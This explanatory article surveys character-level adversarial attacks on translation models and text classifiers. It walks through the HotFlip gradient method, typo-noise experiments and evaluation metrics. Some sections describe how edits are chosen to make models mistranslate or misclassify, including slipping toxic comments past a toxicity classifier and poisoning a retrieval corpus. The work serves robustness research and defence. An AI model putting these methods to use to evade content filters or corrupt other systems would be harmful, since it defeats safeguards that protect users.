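# Character-level adversarial attacks on neural machine translation: HotFlip, typos and subword tokenisation

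## Characters, tokens and translation models

Neural machine translation uses a single trained neural network to translate sentences from one language into another. A character-level adversarial attack changes one or a few letters of the source sentence so that the translation goes wrong, although a human reader would still understand the source. Typing errors can have the same effect. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, measured how misspellings affect three translation systems. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, described a way to compute which letter to change and tried it on a model that sorts news articles by topic. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, later applied the method to translation.

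### From a German sentence to an English one

One test sentence in *Character-based Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2016) is *die Premierminister Indiens und Japans trafen sich in Tokio* ("the prime ministers of India and Japan met in Tokyo"). A network works on numbers, so a program first splits the text into input units and gives each unit a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers. In the simplest arrangement, the units are whole words and the vectors come from a table with one row per word, so this sentence becomes nine vectors. Training sets the numbers in the table together with all the other parameters.

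The encoder turns these nine vectors into nine new ones that also reflect the surrounding words. In the recurrent networks of that period, it reads the sentence twice, once from each end, and joins the two results at every position, so the new vector for *trafen* ("met") also depends on *Premierminister* and *Tokio*. We write hₛ for the new vector at source position s.

The decoder writes the English one unit at a time. At step t it forms a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, cₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ hₛ. The attention weights αₜₛ set how much each source position counts for the next word. The decoder then uses cₜ, its internal state and the previous word to compute a probability for every entry in its output vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable entry at each step, while beam search keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa's model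 translated the Tokyo sentence as "the Prime Ministers of India and Japan met in Tokyo".

One bad input vector can therefore cause errors in more than one output word. The encoder mixes it into neighbouring vectors, and the decoder chooses each word partly from the words it has already written, including any wrong ones.

Later systems mostly replace the recurrent network with a transformer, in which every position draws on every other directly through attention. Many large language models also have no separate encoder. Peters and Martins (2024) explain in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that such a model treats the source sentence as part of the text that the decoder continues.

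### Three ways of reading the source

Word-level models look up each word in a table, which has no row for words that never occurred in training. They replace any missing word, including most misspellings, with a single "unknown" symbol. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, three of which are relevant here.

*Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (Lee, Cho and Hofmann, 2016) introduced char2char, a model that reads characters without dividing them into words. It needs only about 300 symbols, but its input sequences are long. A German sentence is on average six times longer in characters than in words, and the computation required for attention grows with the square of the length. The encoder therefore shortens the text before passing it to the recurrent layer. Filters, which are small pattern detectors one to eight characters wide,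 slide along the sentence, and the network keeps only the strongest response of each filter within every stretch of five characters. This reduces the Tokyo sentence, which has 59 characters including spaces, to about twelve vectors. The decoder also writes character by character.

A charCNN model keeps the word as its unit but computes the word's vector from the letters. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, designed this component for predicting the next word of a text, and Costa-jussà and Fonollosa placed it at the front of a translation model. For *trafen* the network looks up a small vector for each of the six letters and slides its filters over them. A filter three letters wide gives one number each for *tra*, *raf*, *afe* and *fen* (and a few more at the edges, where the model adds markers for the start and end of the word). In symbols, a filter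 H of width w gives

f[i] = tanh(⟨C[i … i+w−1], H⟩ + b),

where C holds the letter vectors side by side, b is a constant, and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up". The network keeps only the largest value, y = maxᵢ f[i]. Belinkov and Bisk used a thousand filters, each six letters wide, so each word became a list of a thousand numbers.

Every string of letters, *trafem* as well as *trafen*, gets a vector in this way, so there are no unknown words on the source side. This may also be a weakness. The *HotFlip* paper suggests that the space of word vectors becomes so dense that changing one letter can move a word's vector close to that of another word.

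Subword models use units between characters and words in size. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, gave the network a fixed vocabulary of word pieces built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols. Frequent words stay whole, and rare ones are split into pieces, down to single letters if necessary. One of their models translated "health research institutes" into German as *Gesundheits|forsch|ungsinstitu|ten*, four tokens whose boundaries have little to do with grammar. BPE greatly reduces the vocabulary without making the text much longer. Their German training text contains 100 million words, with 1.75 million distinct words, or 550 million characters. BPE turned it into 112 million tokens, with only 63,000 distinct tokens.

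Each subword token has its own row in the table of vectors, as whole words did in earlier models, and nothing in the row records how the token is spelled. Two tokens that differ by one letter have similar vectors only to the extent that training has made them similar.

### Edits, budgets and attackers

All the attacks and most of the typing errors in this literature come down to four character edits. The examples change *trafen*.

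| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | replaces one letter with another | trafen → trafem |
| Insertion | adds one letter | trafen → traffen |
| Deletion | removes one letter | trafen → tafen |
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring letters | trafen → tarfen |

Some edits produce a real word, and the model is not at fault for translating that word. For example, changing the *f* in *trafen sich* ("met") to a *t* gives *traten sich* ("kicked each other"), so a translation that says the prime ministers kicked each other is correct. In their translation experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of *Nacht* ("night") and *nackt* ("naked"), and they allowed an edit only if the new string was not in the vocabulary. Whether an experiment has such a rule considerably affects how its results should be interpreted.

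An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that a model errs on it. The limit is called the edit budget, written r, and without one the attacker could simply type a different sentence. The *HotFlip* experiments allowed changes to 10% of the characters in a news text. The translation attacks of 2018 allowed changes to up to 20% of the characters when the aim was to remove or replace a chosen word, which is about ten edits for the Tokyo sentence. When the aim was general damage, they allowed one edit in every word.

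The budget is a proxy for whether readers still take the text to mean the same thing, which is harder to measure. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked this for their news classifier by giving crowd workers 600 texts, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but sorting an article under sports or business is much easier than recovering every name and negation in it, as a translation must.

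Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and the gradients computed from them. A black-box attack uses neither. The attacker makes edits at random or by rule, and may submit each altered sentence to the system to check the output. Ordinary typos are, in effect, black-box edits made by accident.

### Log-loss and gradient

A white-box attacker needs a number that rises as the translation gets worse. The usual choice is the log-loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct translation. If the model gives the right next word a probability of one half, that word adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6. For a source sentence x and a correct translation y made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on,

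J(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

Training lowers J by adjusting the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises J by adjusting x.

The gradient of the loss J gives, for each number in the input, how fast J would rise if that number increased slightly. To turn letters into numbers, Ebrahimi and colleagues write the j-th letter of the i-th word as a one-hot vector xᵢⱼ, which has one place for every letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter that is there and 0 everywhere else. In the Tokyo sentence, x₆₄, the fourth letter of the sixth word, has its 1 at *f*. The gradient ∇ₓJ then has an entry for each letter of the alphabet at each position in the text, including the letters that are not there, and one forward and one backward pass through the network compute all the entries. HotFlip compares these entries to estimate which edit would raise the loss most.

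HotFlip's letter-by-letter calculation works for char2char and charCNN models because they take letters as input and every step from the letters to the loss is differentiable. It does not work for subword models, because a fixed, non-differentiable procedure splits the text into tokens before it enters the network. An attacker with full access to a subword model can use the gradient for each token to estimate the effect of replacing it with any of the tens of thousands of others, but the gradient has no entry for changing a letter within the token. To find the effect of a misspelling, the attacker has to split the misspelled text into tokens and run the model on them. Most current translation systems are not character-level models, so HotFlip's calculation does not apply to them.

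### Scoring a damaged translation

BLEU is the older of the two scores that recur in this literature. It counts how many words and short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, gives no credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does, and penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

The Tokyo sentence shows how crude this is. The reference reads "India and Japan prime ministers meet in Tokyo". Five of the ten words in the charCNN output quoted above match it exactly, including capitals. A word-level model that Costa-jussà and Fonollosa used for comparison produced "Prime Minister of India and Japan met in Tokyo", which wrongly implies that the two countries share a prime minister. It has the same five matches in nine words, so its match rate is higher. Such accidents tend to even out over a test set of a thousand sentences,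 but BLEU is still a poor guide to whether the meaning of a particular sentence has changed.

COMET is a neural network. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, describe it as a multilingual language model further trained to predict human ratings from the source, the output and the reference. It can give credit for a paraphrase. Most reports use a nominal scale of 0 to 100, which is misleading at the lower end. When Zouhar and colleagues tested the 2022 version, a working commercial system scored between 80 and 86, but a file of empty lines still scored between 34 and 39, as did, approximately, fluent sentences unrelated to the source. A fall from 85 to 40 therefore means that a system has lost practically all of its translation quality.

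*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) is the best guide to small differences in score. It compares metric scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. A gap of 2.34 BLEU points between two systems agreed with the human ranking about 80% of the time, as did a gap of 0.56 points on the 2022 version of COMET. No BLEU gap, however large, reached 90% agreement. BLEU did worst on systems from different teams, where a two-point lead predicted the human ranking hardly better than chance. These figures compare different systems on ordinary text, so they apply only loosely to comparisons of one system on clean and misspelled text. Many of the losses from misspelling are also far larger than these gaps. When Belinkov and Bisk swapped two inner letters in every German word of four letters or more, all three of their systems lost over 24 BLEU points.

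When a system is tested on misspelled input, the reference is still the translation of the sentence the writer meant, because the test measures whether the system recovers that sentence. BLEU doesn't use the source, so it needs no other adjustment. COMET does, and Peters and Martins give it the clean source instead of the misspelled one. Otherwise the typo could affect both the translation and COMET's scoring of it, and a drop in the score could come from either. This assumes that the misspelled sentence still means what the clean one meant, which is another reason to exclude edits like *traten*.

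### Two claims to test

The first claim, from the HotFlip work, is that well-chosen edits harm models that read characters far more than random edits do. A fair test keeps the model and the kinds and number of edits fixed, and varies only how the attacker chooses them. The aim of the attack also matters. Random edits may damage a fragile model's translations so badly that choosing the edits carefully adds little further harm, yet still fail to replace one particular word.

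The second claim is that subword splitting makes typos worse. Peters and Martins explain that one wrong letter changes a sequence of characters only slightly but can give a subword model entirely different tokens. They also describe the evidence that character models are more robust as mixed. Testing this claim requires models that differ in little besides how they read the source, and such pairs are rare. Belinkov and Bisk's three systems are not a clean comparison, because they trained the charCNN model themselves on transcripts of TED talks and took the other two ready-made.

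The first translation model attacked with HotFlip has no subword tokens on its source side, so subword tokenisation cannot have caused its failures. Testing a subword model on random typos, in turn, does not show how it would respond to edits chosen to cause errors.

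## What ordinary misspellings do to a translation

Misspellings can ruin a translation even when no attacker chose them. Belinkov and Bisk misspelled many of the words in German, Czech and French transcripts of TED talks, then measured how well three kinds of system could still translate the text into English. Two of them, charCNN and char2char, read characters, and the third, built with the translation toolkit Nematus, read BPE tokens.

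All three are obsolete recurrent networks from around 2017, and the size of their losses no longer describes current systems. Peters and Martins found much smaller losses in large multilingual models and language models. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that typos still make open language models worse at translation and other tasks. The older results matter mainly because many later attempts to make translation more robust started from them.

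### Five kinds of misspelling

Belinkov and Bisk produced four kinds of synthetic noise by rule and collected a fifth, natural noise, from human writers. The examples in the table are misspellings of *erfahren* ("to experience"), and the last is an error that a person actually made.

| Noise | What it does | Words affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring inner letters | four letters or more | erfharen |
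| Mid | shuffles all letters but the first and last | four letters or more | ehrafren |
| Rand | shuffles all letters | every word | nfrehrae |
| Key | replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | every word | erdahren |
| Nat | puts in a recorded human error | every word that has one on record | erfaren |

These kinds of noise change a large share of the words in a sentence. In the nine-word Tokyo sentence from the previous section, Swap would misspell six words and Key would misspell all nine. Nat replaced 40% of the words in the German test set, or three to four words in a sentence of that length. Belinkov and Bisk also don't mention checking whether the new string is a real word. Rand can turn *ein* ("a") into *nie* ("never"), and no system could be expected to undo that reliably.

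### Scores on misspelled talks

The BLEU scores below come from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break*. All the models had trained on clean text only.

| Source | System | Clean | Nat | Key | Swap | Mid | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German | Nematus (BPE) | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |
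| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 7.13 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 |
| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 2.88 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Czech | Nematus (BPE) | 29.65 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 |

For French they tested only the charCNN model, which fell from 42.54 to 10.52 with Swap and to 17.42 with Nat.

Belinkov and Bisk expected keyboard typos (Key) to be much easier to translate than shuffled letters, because most of the word stays intact. In German, however, Key did more damage than Mid to all three systems, and Nematus scored 0.61, which means that its output had almost nothing in common with the reference. Part of the reason may be that Key also misspells short words such as *der*, *in* and *ist*, which Swap and Mid leave alone. The columns therefore differ in how many words are misspelled as well as in how they are misspelled. This is also true of Nat, where the scores are higher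 but about 60% of the German words are still correct.

Human readers cope with misspellings much better than translation systems do. Belinkov and Bisk cite an experiment in which scrambled letters slowed reading by only 11%, though they add that most of this psychological research concerns English. They also tried a German version of a popular internet text, written in scrambled words to demonstrate its claim that the order of the letters inside a word does not matter. A native speaker who had never seen the text translated it correctly.

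The three systems failed on it in different ways. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its English output unchanged, and turned *speilt* (for *spielt*, "plays") into "splashed". The char2char model produced a repetitive but mostly grammatical statement about the important features of Cambridge University. The charCNN model produced text about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". A reader would notice at once that the Nematus output was wrong. The char2char output is more misleading because much of it looks like a translation.

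### Does the BPE system do worst?

Nematus has the lowest German score, or close to it, in four of the five noise columns, but the comparison cannot show that subword tokens are the cause. Belinkov and Bisk trained only the charCNN model on TED talks, so its German training text, 210,000 sentence pairs, closely resembled the test text. The systems also differ in their English output, which charCNN produces as whole words, char2char as characters, and Nematus as subword tokens. Any of these differences could affect the scores.

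Nematus has the best score on Czech text with natural errors, 11.88, but it also started from the highest clean score and lost the most points, 17.8 against 14.3 for char2char. In Czech, char2char kept 44% of its clean score, Nematus 40% and the charCNN model 39%. In German, char2char kept 42%, Nematus 31% and the charCNN model 40%. The ranking depends on the language and on whether the models are compared by the points they keep or the points they lose.

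A few months earlier, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) had made a better-controlled comparison in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They trained two German–English models, one with BPE tokens as input and the other with characters, on the same text from a 2016 translation competition. Both models used a recurrent network to combine each word's units into one vector, and both produced English in BPE tokens, so they differed mainly in their input units.

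| Test text | BPE source | Character source |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps, 5% of positions | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Flips, 5% of characters | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Inner letters of every word shuffled | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Mixture of clean and misspelled sentences | 21.9 | 21.1 |

If words average six letters, a 5% rate means roughly one typo in every three or four words, far fewer than in most of Belinkov and Bisk's tests. Swaps at this rate lowered the BPE model's score by 11.8 BLEU points and the character model's by 5.7. Flips lowered them by 15.5 and 9.0. Shuffled letters ruined both models' translations. The BPE model's larger drops under swaps and flips are fairly good evidence that reading subwords made it more fragile, although they come from one pair of models and one language direction.

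The last row does not fit the others. In the mixture, half the sentences are clean, 20% have swaps, 20% have flips and 10% have shuffled words. Weighting the separate scores in those proportions gives about 25 for the character model and about 23 for the BPE model. BLEU does not average exactly like this, but the character model falls four points short, which is a large gap, and Heigold and colleagues do not explain it.

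Their noise was also cruder than real typos. Flips drew on the whole character set, so a digit or punctuation mark could land in the middle of a word. Numbers could change too. In one of their examples, a price of $10.74 becomes $1.074, and they concede that a human reader could not recover the original. Some of the lost points therefore reflect information missing from the source.

### Smaller numbers of errors

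Few people misspell 40% of their words. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested lower rates of natural errors, also on TED talks. Their model was a transformer with a charCNN at the front. The following scores are for the version trained on clean text.

| Source | Words misspelled | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
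| German | none | 34.20 |
| German | 2.44% | 32.73 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 |
| Czech | none | 27.48 |
| Czech | 1.56% | 26.63 |
| Czech | 6.14% | 24.31 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 |

The German BLEU score falls roughly in proportion to the number of errors, by about 0.6 points for each 1% of words misspelled. The Czech score falls by about half a point. There is no sign of a threshold below which errors are harmless or above which the model suddenly breaks down. At the highest German error rate, the transformer did about as badly as Belinkov and Bisk's recurrent charCNN model, which scored 14.02 with 40% of the words misspelled, so replacing the recurrent network had not by itself solved the problem.

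The loss of a point and a half at the lowest German dose is an average over the whole test set. The German talks have about 19 words to a sentence, so at that dose most sentences contain no misspelling. The loss comes from the minority that do, and the average understates how much worse their translations get.

Karpukhin and colleagues also cite earlier research that found few outright misspellings even in social media text. The lower rates of misspelling are probably closer to what a translation system receives in practice, except in texts such as learners' essays.

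### The errors people make

There was no collection of misspelled texts with translations, so Belinkov and Bisk made one. They took pairs of correct and misspelled words from existing records of corrections and built a look-up table for each language. The French pairs came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then went through the TED transcripts and replaced every word that had an entry with its misspelling, choosing at random if there were several.

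The German table had only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, but it covered 40% of the test text because many of these words are common. Among words longer than four letters, it covered only 25%. The Czech table had 6,036 words and covered 51% of the test text. The misspellings come from human writers, but the program misspells a listed word every time it appears, whereas a human writer usually spells it correctly.

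Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, meaning that the writer spelled the word as it sounds. German speakers pronounce a final *d* like a *t*, for instance, which explains *Tud* for *Tut*. Another 32% left out a letter, as in *Babysiter*. The remaining third included wrong verb forms, swapped letters, inserted letters and spelling variants. A few words contained several errors, such as *Deitellhandfachfrau* for *Detailhandelsfachfrau* (a woman trained in retail).

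None of the four kinds of synthetic noise leaves out letters or follows pronunciation. Key noise replaces *s* with a letter near it on the keyboard, while a German writer may replace it with *z*, which is farther away but can sound similar. Belinkov and Bisk think this mismatch helps to explain why training on their synthetic noise did little to help models handle natural errors. Later experiments with other noise rules qualified that finding.

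The *s*–*z* confusion also produces real words, such as *zieht* ("pulls") for *sieht* ("sees"). Another recorded error that is a real word is *Diene* ("serve") for *Deine* ("your"). As with *traten* in the previous section, translating *zieht* as "pulls" is a mistake only if the rest of the sentence makes the intended word clear. Some of the loss in the Nat column may come from sentences where the intended word is unclear.

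Some rules for generating typos imitate human typing better than others. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a letter only with one on a neighbouring key and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. They asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from this program and half from one that ignored the keyboard. English raters accepted on average 10.0 of the 15 keyboard-based sentences and 4.8 of the others, and German raters accepted 8.9 and 5.3. Arabic raters' judgements showed no significant difference. The language models in the study also performed better on the keyboard-based typos, perhaps because their training text contained similar ones. Tests with random edits may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary typos harm such models.

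### Google Translate and a spell-checker

Commercial systems of the time had the same weakness. In February 2017, Heigold and colleagues gave Google Translate an English complaint about a card payment for a meal, which it translated perfectly into German. They then swapped neighbouring letters in several words, so that *menu* became *mneu* and *on* became *no*. Google Translate left *Mneu* unchanged and translated *no* as *nicht* ("not"), so the German phrase meant "the total not my receipt". Although *no* is a real word, an English reader would see immediately that the writer meant *on*.

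An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before translating. Belinkov and Bisk translated their talks with Google Translate, once clean and once with natural errors. They then ran the misspelled versions through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every error it found, and translated the result.

| Source | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
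| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the lost points in German and less than a fifth in French, but made the Czech translation slightly worse. Belinkov and Bisk observed that the checker often had only one suggestion for a French or German error but offered a long list for a Czech one, because a Czech word has many inflected forms that differ by a letter or two. The first suggestion is often wrong, and automatically accepting it then replaces a visible misspelling with a correctly spelled word in the wrong case, number or person, which leaves the translation system no sign of an error. A person choosing from the same list would presumably have done better, so the Czech result is evidence against this simple kind of automatic correction rather than spell-checking in general.

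## How HotFlip chooses which character to change

Belinkov and Bisk add misspellings without regard to their effect on the model's output. HotFlip uses the model's gradient to predict which single edit will raise the loss most. An attacker could find that edit exactly by running the model on every possible edit, but this would take many runs. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, including capitals, digits and punctuation marks, each of the 200 letters in a text of 20 ten-letter words has 59 possible replacements, so testing them all takes about 12,000 runs. HotFlip ranks the replacements after one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

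### A flip as a vector

In the one-hot notation from the first section, the vector xᵢⱼ has a 1 in the entry for the j-th letter of the i-th word. Replacing the letter a with the letter b changes the 1 at a to a 0 and the 0 at b to a 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues write this change as a vector v with −1 at a, +1 at b, and 0 everywhere else. Adding v to x, the vector for the whole text, gives the altered text exactly.

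The attacker wants to know how much the loss rises, which is J(x + v) − J(x). HotFlip approximates this by treating the loss as a straight line that starts at x:

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v.

The right-hand side is the directional derivative of J along v, the rate at which the loss rises as the input begins to move from x towards x + v. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Only two entries of v are not zero, so only two terms remain:

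score(a → b) = ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾.

HotFlip scores a flip by subtracting the old letter's gradient entry from the new letter's. It subtracts the old entry because a flip also removes the old letter. If the old letter's entry is negative, removing the letter raises the loss.

The gradient has entries even for letters that do not occur in the text. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain why in *ADAPT*, where they use the same kind of gradient to find texts that activate a chosen feature inside a language model. A network normally fetches a unit's vector from a table by its row number, and that step has no derivative. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same row, but has a derivative for every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros. If w_b is the table's vector for the letter b, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the letter vector at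 this position, then the entry for b is w_b · g. The score for changing a to b is therefore (w_b − w_a) · g, the change in the letter's vector multiplied by the slope of the loss.

### An example with three letters

Suppose the text contains the German word *tag* ("day", written here without its capital). The gradient entries in this table are invented.

| Position | Old letter and entry | New letter and entry | Score | Result |
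|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t, −0.05 | s, 0.55 | 0.60 | sag |
| 2 | a, 0.10 | o, 0.45 | 0.35 | tog |
| 3 | g, −0.30 | k, 0.20 | 0.50 | tak |

The flip to *tak* scores higher than the flip to *tog*, although the entry for *k* is less than half the entry for *o*, because removing the *g* adds 0.30 to the first score and removing the *a* subtracts 0.10 from the second. An attacker who picked the new letter with the larger entry would choose the weaker edit.

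The flip to *sag* has the highest score, but *sag* is a German word ("say"), so the vocabulary rule from the first section excludes it and HotFlip chooses *tak*. The rule does not ensure that people can recover the original word. When one letter of a three-letter word is wrong, the reader has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

An insertion moves the later letters of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a chain of flips. Inserting an *h* after the *t* of *tag* gives *thag*. The second position changes from *a* to *h*, the third from *g* to *a*, and the fourth from a filler symbol to *g*. HotFlip scores the insertion by adding the three differences. A deletion moves the later letters to the left. Removing the *a* gives *tg*, which flips *a* to *g* and *g* to the filler. The chain stops at the end of the word because the model gives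 every word its own row of n positions and fills the unused ones. The translation version of HotFlip adds swaps, which are flips at two neighbouring positions.

Allowing insertions and deletions roughly doubles the number of candidates. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit of (|V| + 1)(2L + 1) texts within one flip, insertion or deletion of a text with L characters and an alphabet of |V| symbols. For the 200-letter text, this limit is 24,461.

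The raw score of a chain of flips is the sum of several differences, so it is not comparable with the score of a single flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each score by √(2N), the length of a vector made up of N flips. Suppose the three differences for *thag* are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25. Their sum, 0.80, is higher than the 0.50 for *tak*. But dividing 0.80 by √6 gives 0.33, while dividing 0.50 by √2 gives 0.35, so *tak* scores higher after the correction. In their later work on translation, they tried this correction and a similar one, and found that neither made much difference.

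### Searching for several edits

One edit is often not enough to change the model's output, and the number of combinations grows very fast. The 200-letter text has about 12,000 single flips but about 69 million pairs. HotFlip therefore builds up a combination one edit at a time. In a greedy search, the attacker applies the edit with the highest score, runs the model forward and backward on the new text to get a new gradient, and repeats this until the attack succeeds or the budget r runs out.

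The best first edit may not belong to the best combination. A beam search keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step and extends all of them. For classifiers, Ebrahimi and colleagues rank a sequence of edits c₁, c₂, c₃ by the sum of its estimated gains,

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃,

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first edit, and x₂ the text after two. The errors in the individual estimates can accumulate along the way. The translation version avoids this by adding the estimate for the next edit to the true loss of the text so far, which the forward pass has already computed. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that this worked better.

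A beam search needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam width of 10 and a budget of 10% of the characters, the 200-letter text takes about 200 of each. Computing the exact loss of every flip at every step would take on the order of brL|V| forward passes, or 2.4 million for this text. The fastest variant, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call one-shot, computes the gradient once and changes every word at the same time, ignoring any interaction between the edits.

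In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much the search matters. They attacked a character-level toxic-comment classifier and counted the flips needed to stop it from labelling a toxic comment as toxic. About 15% of the comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, which take many flips to disguise, so the last column leaves them out.

| Method | Flips, all comments | Flips, other 85% |
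|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, beam width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

On most comments, the gradient cuts the number of flips from about 25 to about two, and a wider beam adds almost nothing. The beam helps mainly with the repetitive comments. Gil and colleagues built their own variant, HotFlip+, because the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". It uses the gradient to shortlist flips, then runs the model on them to measure their actual effect. HotFlip+ needs about a third fewer flips than a beam of width 5, but each attack takes more than five times as long.

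### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues first tested HotFlip on AG's News, which contains news articles in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology). It has 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles. Their classifier places the charCNN component in front of a recurrent network and misclassifies 8.27% of the unaltered test articles. They attacked a tenth of the test set, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters.

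One of the articles describes the South African township of Soweto celebrating its centenary "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gave the class "world" a probability of 57%. After HotFlip changed *mood* to *mooP*, it gave "science and technology" 95%. For a second article, about British party politics, the classifier initially gave "world" a higher probability, 75%, but after HotFlip changed *opposition* to *oBposition*, it gave "business" 94%. Neither edit looks much like a typing error. HotFlip can choose any symbol in the alphabet, so it often puts capitals, digits or punctuation marks in the middle of a word.

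The number of edits depends on the minimum probability, or confidence, that the classifier must assign to the wrong class for an attack to count as a success. At a confidence of 0.5, Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Even at 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. Greedy search did less well, especially at high confidence. A black-box attack that tried random changes to any character and checked the classifier's response had a lower success rate than the white-box attack. About 80% of HotFlip's edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

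In the human study mentioned in the first section, crowd workers sorted altered articles almost as accurately as unaltered ones. The 600 articles came equally from the four classes, and the classifier had sorted all of them correctly before the attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues selected only successful attacks, so the classifier misclassified all 300 altered articles. The 300 unaltered articles were not the originals of the altered ones, and with samples of this size, the 1.78-point difference in median accuracy could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the edits rarely hide an article's topic.

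Changing whole words makes it much harder to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to a word-level sentiment classifier, where a flip replaces one word with another. Flipping "good" to "bad" would change the correct answer, so they required the two words to have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found successful attacks with one or two flips for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

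### Comparing the estimate with the true loss

The attacks succeed often enough to show that the gradient is useful. To test its accuracy, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the estimated and true increases in loss on German sentences in the translation paper. They applied the flip with the highest estimated increase to every word of a sentence at once, then compared the actual rise in log-loss with the sum of the estimates. The Spearman correlation was 0.61, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. The true increases were also more spread out than the estimates, so the gradient is better at ranking edits than at predicting the size of their effects.

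The correlation of 0.61 is an imperfect measure of how well HotFlip ranks competing edits, because it compares totals for whole sentences, whereas HotFlip has to choose between edits to the same sentence. Longer sentences have more words to flip, so both totals tend to be higher, and this alone can produce a positive correlation. Flipping every word at once probably lowers the correlation, because the flips interact and a sum of separate estimates can't capture those interactions.

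In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) made a more direct comparison, although with tokens rather than letters. They attacked models that retrieve documents for a search query, and ranked possible replacement tokens both by gradient and by true effect. The best token ranked first by gradient only 9% of the time, but was in the top ten 58% of the time. This is far better than chance with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. It also explains why a method such as HotFlip+, which checks a shortlist, finds better edits than one that uses only the highest-scoring candidate.

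### Why one letter is a large step

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current text, and a straight line with that slope is accurate only for small steps. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that make language models malfunction, restricts its estimates to nearby tokens for this reason. The network could process an input that was nine-tenths *g* and one-tenth *k*, but text can contain only whole letters. A flip therefore covers the whole distance from one letter's vector to the other's, and the slope may change along the way.

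The flip from *tag* to *tak* had a score of 0.50, which is the slope of the loss at the start. If the slope rises steadily to 1.50 by the time the *g* has fully become a *k*, the loss actually increases by 1.00, twice the estimate. If the slope falls steadily to −0.50 instead, the loss rises and then returns to its original value.

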